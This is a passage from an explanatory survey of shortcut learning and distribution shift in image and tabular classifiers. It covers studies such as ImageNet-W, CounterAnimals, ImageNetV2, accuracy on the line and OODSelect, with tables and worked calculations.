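Unlike texture, which is present in every photograph, some cues are specific to one class. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class, for cardboard boxes, have a watermark across the middle in Chinese characters, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has one. ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those correctly, compared with 76% across all classes, and saliency maps suggested that it had learned to rely on the watermark.

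To test this, Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. They measured the change in accuracy across all classes and on cartons alone. The characters in the watermark mean "shortcut", but the exact wording made little difference to the effect.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
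|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50 | Repainted ImageNet | 60.1% | −17.3 points | +52 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 points | +34 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web pictures with captions | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +12 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, about 2 billion web pictures with captions | 77.9% | −3.6 points | +16 points |

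ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet. The letters after it indicate the model's size, from B (base) through L (large) and H (huge) to bigG. A smaller final number means the model divides the picture into smaller patches. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models that Li and colleagues list.

Part of this fall in accuracy may come from the watermark hiding the object. If the shortcut caused most of the errors, the models should have mislabeled many other objects as cartons. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.56 points, much less than the 26.7-point loss of accuracy. For the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's pictures, that probability rose by only 0.01 points, so nearly all of its lost accuracy must have another cause.

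The results on cartons are more convincing. Every model in the table classified cartons better with the watermark, even though partly covering a box shouldn't make it easier to recognise. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a rise of 12 points is six pictures, but all of the models improved. Li and colleagues also found carton pictures with watermarks in LAION, which may explain why CLIP learned the cue without training on ImageNet.

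The network trained on repainted pictures gained even more from the watermark than the standard network did. Making texture useless did not stop it from relying on the watermark.

### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that, unlike the watermark in the carton pictures, are almost impossible to see. Compressing a picture as a JPEG, resizing it or taking it with a particular camera leaves faint patterns in the pixels.

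One test classifies a picture by finding the labelled pictures whose internal features in the network are most similar to its own. In one version, the test picture has the same JPEG settings as the labelled pictures of its own class, and the other classes have different settings. In the other version, the test picture has the same settings as the labelled pictures of the wrong classes, and its own class has different settings. A network insensitive to JPEG traces would do equally well in both versions, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the traces interfere with recognition.

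Stojnić and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how closely JPEG settings were linked to image class. The value was low in both the usual version of ImageNet (0.047) and the larger ImageNet-21k (0.067), but networks trained on the larger collection were consistently more sensitive to the traces these settings leave.

Those networks also differed slightly in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the correlation themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, varied the share of pictures that followed the assignment, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The traces interfered more when the correlation was stronger. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set but raised it on a test set with the same correlation,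 as expected of a shortcut. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although only the JPEG settings had changed.

Camera settings are also linked to subject in captioned web pictures. In LAION, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, in which this link was weak, natural or strong. The models trained on the set with the strong link were consistently the most sensitive to camera settings.

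DINOv2 and similar models trained on images alone are less sensitive to the traces but still affected. This is probably partly because their training randomly blurs images and alters their colours, which also weakened the traces' effect on a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet was only mildly sensitive, and the strongest results come from links much stronger than the natural ones. The study shows that networks can learn these cues and why they do so, but not how many everyday errors the cues cause.

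### What scale and better data change

CLIP and its successors did well on tests built around ImageNet's cues, but their own training pictures may contain different cues. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimals dataset to look for these. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each kind of animal, they measured a small CLIP model's accuracy on each background. If accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points, they put the pictures with the highest-accuracy background in the easy set and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard set. CounterAnimals has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard pictures. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

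That model's overall accuracy was 30.2 points lower on the hard set than on the easy one, but it was bound to do badly on the hard set because its own mistakes had determined the sets. Results from other models are fairer evidence. Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in larger models and in models trained on carefully filtered pictures, while training on more unfiltered pictures made little consistent difference.

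| CLIP model | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M, about 400 million pictures | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |

The improvement looks smaller when the error rates are compared as ratios. ViT-B/16 misclassified 26.8% of the easy pictures and 46.8% of the hard ones, so its error rate was 1.7 times as high on the hard set. The larger ViT-bigG misclassified 12.4% and 23.0%, a ratio of 1.9. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when they adjust for a model's general accuracy.

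Some networks trained on ImageNet alone had even smaller drops, such as 7.7 points for the large version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues in CounterAnimals are specific to CLIP's training data. Their choice of pictures must also have contributed, since they selected backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed. They also proved, for a simplified version of CLIP, that matching pictures to captions does not prevent a model from learning a background that strongly correlates with the caption.

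Only part of the drop comes from backgrounds. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, a large CLIP model's drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. The remaining drop is probably there because the animals in the hard set are harder to recognise. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that background errors are about equally common in the two sets.

Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 models more directly, using their own test pictures, which show each object in 20 settings. Their saliency method attributed 14.0% of errors to the background for a small CLIP model from OpenAI, ViT-B/32, and 15.9% for the most accurate model, a ViT-H/14. Because the larger model made fewer errors overall, these background errors occurred on 7.3% of all pictures for the small model and 5.5% for the large one. When the object was shown at a different scale, the figures rose to about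 30% and 18%. Size helps, but even the best of these models often relies on the background when the object is hard to see.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training on filtered data reduces background reliance, though their evidence is more mixed than that from CounterAnimals. Their ViT-L/14 results slightly support this conclusion, but 23.6% of the errors made by the ViT-B/32 model trained on DataComp were attributed to the background, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's version.

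The effect of scale is different for other cues. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures that contain a misleading cue but not the object. Larger versions were better at recognizing that the object was absent. CLIP did better than simple linear classifiers, but much worse when the picture contained printed words or the class name had two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine.

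These results suggest that dependence on backgrounds weakens most consistently as models grow, although an unusual background still raises the error rate. Reliance on texture fell sharply when researchers changed the training pictures but kept the network the same size. Models trained on far larger collections still use watermarks on cartons and traces of the camera as cues, because those collections contain the same correlations. More data helps mainly when it includes enough examples that break the link between cue and label, as with the pneumonia classifier when both hospitals had the same rate of disease.

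## Does a fall in accuracy on new data prove that the model used a shortcut?

No, a fall in accuracy shows only that the new data differ from the old in some way that affects the model. One possible difference is that a cue no longer predicts the label as well, but other differences can lower the accuracy of a model that uses no shortcut. The new examples may be harder, or more of their labels may be wrong. The classes may occur in different proportions, the inputs may be of a kind the model has never seen, or the label may depend on different things in the new setting.

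### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set that matched the old one as closely as possible. They collected candidate pictures from Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, with similar search terms and upload dates. They then showed these pictures in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to select every picture of a given class. The grids also included some pictures from ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report accuracy. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

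For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the old ones. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four new goldfish pictures in that range. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the best model on the old pictures, dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking barely changed: PNASNet moved from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A straight line, an example of the pattern called accuracy on the line, predicted the new scores well:

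new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Chance can't explain the fall, because the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Wrong labels are also an unlikely cause, since Recht and colleagues reviewed the new pictures by hand and removed the mislabelled ones. Label errors could matter more in a less carefully checked dataset. If a model is right 90% of the time and a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be about 81%.

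Researchers might also have inflated the old scores by tuning their models on the same validation pictures for years. If so, the later models, which would have benefited most from this tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. This doesn't rule out the possibility that tuning inflated every model's score equally.

Recht and colleagues' main explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made two more test sets from the same candidates, using different rules for selection frequency:

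| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points, although all three sets had correct labels and came from the same source.

Recht and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model in which difficulty alone lowers accuracy and preserves the ranking. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

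accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose σ = 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with skill 1.5 drops from 85.6% to 76.0%, and one with skill 1 drops from 76.0% to 63.8%. The better classifier loses less, as it did on ImageNetV2.

However, difficulty and shortcuts can overlap, since a picture may be hard for a model because it lacks a familiar cue. Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. On the pictures that the models found hardest, people's average accuracy was about the same for old and new ones. Those new pictures were apparently no harder for people, and the experiment doesn't establish why they were harder for the models.

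### The statistical bias in ImageNetV2

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of the fall came from the way the pictures were matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips each coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time and look rigged. On later flips, that coin will land heads only about half the time.

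Flickr searches return many poor examples of a class, and ImageNet's makers had already filtered most of those out of the original dataset. If eight of ten workers select a new picture, it is therefore more likely than an old picture with the same score to be a mediocre example that scored well by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture. The average was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new pictures were therefore harder than the old ones, although the earlier measurements had made them seem slightly easier. Engstrom and colleagues also rebuilt the test set from the original data using five workers' answers per picture instead of ten. The fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as they expected from noisier estimates.

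They then estimated how far accuracy would have fallen if the true selection frequencies had matched. Simple reweighting with the new measurements reduced the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for small samples reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the workers' answers reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. After this last correction, the slope of the line was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the later models no longer had a clear advantage, which weakens the evidence against inflated scores.

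The models did misclassify the new pictures, so the original accuracy figures still stand. But about 8 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy came from a difference in selection frequency that Recht and colleagues had tried to remove. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may come from differences between workers or changes over the years in how workers judge pictures.

### Class frequencies and unfamiliar inputs

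A change in class frequencies can lower accuracy even if the model handles each class as well as before. A model that recognises 70% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones has an accuracy of 92.5% if a tenth of the patients are sick, but 82.5% if half are. Reporting accuracy separately for each class avoids this problem, as does using AUC, which compares one example from each class at a time.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, used AUC to test nine general-purpose models for tabular data. One of their datasets, HELOC, comes from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The task is to predict whether people will repay a home equity loan, and the share who do differs between the old and new data. AUC fell on the new data, most for a model called Mitra. Loza and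 colleagues attribute the fall to the change in class frequencies, but that change alone would leave a fixed model's AUC the same on average. Either the borrowers within each class also differed, or part of the fall was due to chance, since the i.i.d. test covered only 278 people.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause a large fall in accuracy even when the model hasn't used a shortcut. Hu and colleagues trained five networks on digits in some colours and tested them on digits in other colours. Accuracy averaged 93.9% on the familiar colours and 37.9% on the new ones. The networks couldn't have used colour as a shortcut, because it carried no information about the digit in training. When Hu and colleagues instead made colour correlate with the digit in training and changed the pairing in the test, accuracy averaged 0.3%. Only this second result was below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests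 that colour misled the networks.

### Splitting the fall into parts

The relation between inputs and labels can also change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. People of the same age and sex may be more likely to have a job in one state than in another, so a rule that works in the first state can fail in the second.

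Their method separates this effect from a change in the mix of inputs. Let P be the training population and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates on people with characteristics x in each. The method compares these rates on a third distribution, S, which gives the most weight to characteristics that are common in both populations:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in the error rate is then

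E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E is the average over the population in the subscript. The middle term measures the changed relation, because it compares error rates on the same mix of people. The two outer terms measure the changed inputs. One covers cases that were already hard in training and become more common, and the other covers hard cases that were rare or absent in training.

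Suppose that the only characteristic is age:

| Age | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of S | Error rate in P | Error rate in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 25 or over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 35% |

The overall error rate rises from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14% to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 35 = 31%. On the shared distribution, the overall rate is 20% with P's error rates and 25% with Q's. Of the 17-point rise, 12 points therefore come from the changed inputs (14% to 20%, and 25% to 31%) and 5 from the changed relation (20% to 25%).

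With many characteristics, nobody can fill in such a table. Cai and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to predict which population a person comes from, and give the most weight to people who are hard to classify. The method needs some labelled data from the new population, but less than training a new model would.

Changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and labels suggest different remedies. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model on data from West Virginia, leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the fall to a changed relation. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another experiment, people aged 25 or under were overrepresented in the training data. The method attributed most of the fall to changed inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy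 on the general population from 69% to 80%.

A shortcut can appear in either part, depending on how the tester describes the inputs. In the earlier cow and camel example, the grass rule's accuracy fell from 95% to 50% when the animals became equally common on both backgrounds. If x records only the background, its distribution hasn't changed, so all 45 points count as a changed relation. If x records both the animal and the background, they count as changed inputs, because cows on sand are still cows but have become more common.

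Cai and colleagues observed a similar dependence in networks that classify land use from satellite images. When they described the images by an ordinary network's internal features, changed inputs accounted for the largest part of its fall in accuracy. They also tested a network trained to produce similar features for old and new images. This training reduced the part due to changed inputs but increased the part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels, and the network did no better overall.

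### Which part dominates in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relation accounted for over half of the fall, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.

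A model predicting incomes lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Such a change explained only 13% of a 6.4-point loss in predicting public health insurance coverage between 2010 and 2017. The study's finding that changed relations cause most of the loss therefore applies mainly to moves between places.

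*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, reached the same conclusion with eight datasets instead of five. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* also found changes in the relation between inputs and labels more often than changes in the inputs, across 7,650 pairs from three census datasets.

Liu and colleagues think the reason is that tables leave out many things that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so they expect changed relations to be less common in images. A large fall on tabular data may therefore occur because no single rule based on the recorded columns works well in both places. To check how much better a model could do, Liu and colleagues compare its error rate on the new data with that of the best model trained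 there. If the rates are 24% and 20%, switching to the best model would remove only a sixth of the errors.

### When only the random seed differs

Another way to investigate a fall is to train the same model several times. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on the validation set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's validation accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

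D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the i.i.d. test don't determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce. Larger models had the same problem. Thirty networks pre-trained on about 300 million pictures had an average validation accuracy of 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast.

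D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect an eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the retina. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, but they calculated that its size was unlikely to explain the greater variation.

Harder pictures can explain why all the networks lose accuracy, but not why some consistently lose more than others on the same pictures. Those differences must come from what the networks learned, but not necessarily from a shortcut, since some networks may be better at classifying pictures with blurred outlines. A uniform fall doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because every network may have learned the same one.

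### Isolating the cue

To attribute a fall in accuracy to a particular cue, a tester needs to hold everything else constant. One way is to compare pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue, as in the editing tests and the spurious score.

D'Amour and colleagues used this approach to look for gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model that they had trained to rate how similar two sentences are. For each occupation, such as doctor, they calculated

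similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

A model that doesn't associate an occupation with either gender should score about zero. Across 100 versions of BERT trained with different random seeds, the correlation between a model's scores and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although the models did almost equally well on the ordinary test.

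Paired inputs measure how sensitive a model is to a cue but not what caused the sensitivity. A network trained without images of sand may misclassify a cow on a beach even if it never learned to associate grass with cows. To check whether the correlation between the cue and the label caused the sensitivity, the tester can train a comparison model on data in which the cue is just as common but is not correlated with the label. The two models should have the same design and number of training examples, and the tester should evaluate them on the same tests.

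Suppose the original model's accuracy falls from 97% on ordinary pictures to 70% on pictures with mismatched backgrounds, while the comparison model's falls from 94% to 88%. The correlation then accounts for about 27 − 6 = 21 points of the original model's fall, and the other 6 points have some other cause. The pneumonia study made this kind of comparison between classifiers trained on data with equal and unequal rates of disease at the two hospitals.

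The tester should train each model several times, because the random seed alone can change a test score. On the pixelated pictures, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.4 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Averaging five runs of each model reduces this to about 1.5 points.

This comparison requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. It also measures how the correlation affects that kind of model in general, so the tester still needs paired inputs to find out how strongly a particular trained model relies on the cue.

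## Can a model do well on new data and still rely on a shortcut?

Yes, because a shortcut keeps working wherever the cue still goes with the label. For example, the grass rule for telling cows from camels still worked when grass became rare. A high OOD score can therefore mean either that a model has learned the intended feature or only that its shortcut still works on the new data.

### Accuracy on the line

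The models that did best on ImageNet also tended to do best on ImageNetV2, with scores close to a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on other variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on satellite images, on wildlife photographs and on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. They define the pattern as

|Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε for every model

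where a is a constant, ε is a small tolerance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If a is positive, the line slopes upwards. The transformation stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 95% to 99% counts for nearly twice as much as one from 90% to 95%.

Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its i.i.d. score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to separate models that do unusually well on new data from models that are better overall. For a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the line for ImageNetV2 predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. If the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. Because the measure compares a model with the others on the line, models that all use the same shortcut to a similar degree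 can all have an effective robustness of about zero.

Some researchers take the line relating i.i.d. and OOD accuracy as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. A model that learns such a shortcut should gain i.i.d. accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. If this happened often, the line would be flat or slope downwards, but on most benchmarks it slopes upwards. Ordinary training also often reaches the highest OOD accuracy, even compared with the many methods designed to stop models from using spurious cues.

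### Tests that leave the shortcut intact

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that both findings result from the choice of test data. A model that uses every correlation in the training data, including the spurious ones, still does well on the new data if the benchmark is misspecified, whereas a well-specified benchmark penalises it.

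*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states that a test is suitable only if the spurious correlation reverses in the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

A small calculation shows why a cue can do harm without reversing. Suppose a classifier gets two readings from each picture, one of the animal and one of the background. Each reading is a signal, positive for cows and negative for camels, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The animal's signal always has strength 1. The background's signal has strength 1 in training and strength r in the new data. The classifier adds w times the background reading to the animal reading and answers "cow" if the total is positive. On the new data,

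accuracy = Φ((1 + w · r) / √(1 + w²))

Training favours w = 1, which gives the highest i.i.d. accuracy, 92.1%. A classifier with w = 0 ignores the background and is right 84.1% of the time on any of these datasets.

| Strength of the background signal in the new data (r) | Uses both readings | Ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
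| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate at r = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that value, the classifier that uses the shortcut scores higher on the test, even though its accuracy has fallen from its i.i.d. level. Below it, the noise in the background reading lowers accuracy more than the remaining signal raises it.

In the same calculation, classifiers with w between 0 and 1 have higher i.i.d. accuracy the more they use the background. If r is 0.7, using it more also improves accuracy on the new data over most of that range, so the line relating the two accuracies slopes upwards. If r is −1, every increase in w lowers accuracy on the new data, so the line slopes downwards.

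Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. In practice, whether it disappears can depend on which models a tester compares. Suppose two classifiers both have w = 1, but the second reads the animal twice as strongly as the first. Their i.i.d. accuracies are 92.1% and 98.3%, and their accuracies with a reversed background are 50.0% and 76.0%. The second classifier does better on both tests, so the line slopes upwards, even though both classifiers would do better on the reversed test if they ignored the background. An upward line is therefore a reason to doubt that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, but not proof that it fails to.

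### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark collections, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers identified only a few well-specified datasets and suggest finding more by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how cues and labels go together without anyone editing the data.

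Colored MNIST can provide a clear example of a harmful shift. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a common version with three sets of digits, named +90%, +80% and −90% for the strength and direction of the link between colour and label. Standard methods did well on the first two sets and poorly on the −90% set, where the link is reversed. Adding a +70% set left a large gap between the worst and typical results, but adding a −80% set made the gap much smaller because models could then learn from data with the reversed link.

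The same dataset can therefore be a good or a bad test for shortcuts, depending on the choice of training and test sets. If a model is trained only on the +90% set, relying on colour would improve its accuracy on the +80% set but reduce it on the −90% set.

In Stanford HAI's article, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, describes a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after they diagnose the condition. A model could score well on new X-rays with the same share of treated patients just by detecting the tube. The test would need enough patients whom doctors had not yet treated to expose this shortcut.

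The researchers recommend testing robustness to spurious cues on benchmarks without accuracy on the line. They also advise against averaging results across datasets, which can hide a failure on one of them, and against choosing models by tests that don't reflect the intended use. A benchmark with accuracy on the line can still help a developer predict average performance on similar data, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model doesn't use a shortcut.

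### Finding the hidden failures with OODSelect

Even a benchmark with a clear upward line can contain many pictures on which the better models do worse. Suppose three models classify the same 100 new pictures:

| Model | i.i.d. accuracy | All 100 new pictures | 60 of the pictures | The other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 67% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 68% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 72% | 93% | 40% |

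As i.i.d. accuracy rises, accuracy on all 100 pictures rises too, but accuracy on the last 40 falls from 60% to 40%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, an algorithm for finding such subsets when nobody knows which pictures belong in them.

They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings. They measure each model's i.i.d. accuracy and record whether it classifies each new example correctly. This gives a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each example.

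The algorithm then looks for a set of S columns on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with i.i.d. accuracy. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so it gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(i.i.d. accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

The correlation uses accuracies transformed by Φ⁻¹, and the second term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers repeat the search for different values of S. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of the usual line, and recommend using the largest subset that meets this threshold.

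They searched seven OOD test sets. Two contain tissue slides from the Camelyon collection, where the task is to detect tumours, and each set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Civil Comments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object, taken from several collections. The PACS test set consists of sketches, and the Terra Incognita pictures come from one new camera site.

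The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation on the full set | Size of subset | Share of full set | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
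| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

All seven full sets show a strong upward trend, and the subsets range in size from a small part of the sketches to most of the X-rays. The rank correlation is positive for the hospital 5 and PACS subsets, so a few unusual models probably produced their negative figures. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use ranks, but this is true only for the X-rays and not for these two subsets.

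The chest X-ray result is the strongest. The models learned from four X-ray collections to tell whether a scan showed any abnormal finding, and the researchers tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The paper gives both −0.46 and −0.60 as the correlation for the subset of 55,000 X-rays, but the negative correlation is clearer in smaller subsets. On 40,000 X-rays, 56% of the test set, the correlation was −0.97 and the rank correlation was −0.98.

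A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not by how much. If a better model lost 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the X-rays and gained 10 points on the rest, its overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points. The correlation on the 77% could still be close to −1. A hospital would need to know the size of the loss before deciding how much the problem matters to patients.

### Could the search produce this pattern by chance?

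A search through tens of thousands of examples can find patterns in noise. Some good models will fail on a particular picture by chance, and an algorithm that selects enough of these pictures can create a downward line. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. Chance failures specific to the first group of models would not have carried over to the last.

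Many models in the last group came from the same architecture family as models in the first, such as two sizes of ResNet, and models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the search with no family in both groups. The negative correlation changed in strength, but their conclusions held.

Random subsets of the same size as the selected ones still showed the upward line. Subsets of the pictures that models most often misclassified usually had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. Exceptions included correlations of −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5. Choosing the pictures least similar to the training data, measured by CLIP's internal features, didn't produce the reversal either.

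Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than randomly selected ones would. This is weaker evidence because every search used the same examples and could have found the same chance patterns each time.

The evidence from the held-out models makes pure chance an unlikely explanation, at least for the X-rays. But these models were tested on the same examples the algorithm had selected. To find out whether the pattern extends to new patients, researchers would need to describe what the selected X-rays have in common, collect new ones that fit the description and test the models on those.

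A real pattern can also arise without a shortcut. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", a better model is more likely to answer "cat" and be marked wrong. A subset with many wrong labels could therefore have a downward line even if every model relied only on the animal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can together be enough to break accuracy on the line. Wrong labels could plausibly explain the pattern in a subset as small as the 250 sketches, but they are unlikely to explain it in one that contains most of the X-rays.

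Salaudeen and colleagues' experiment with vision-language models gives another reason to doubt that wrong labels caused the reversal. These models classified the pictures without training on the benchmark, and those with higher i.i.d. accuracy tended to be more accurate on the selected subsets too, with correlations of at least 0.62. If wrong labels were the cause, the better vision-language models should also have lost points. The researchers warn that this result isn't evidence of robustness, because both sets of pictures may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

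### What the selected examples have in common

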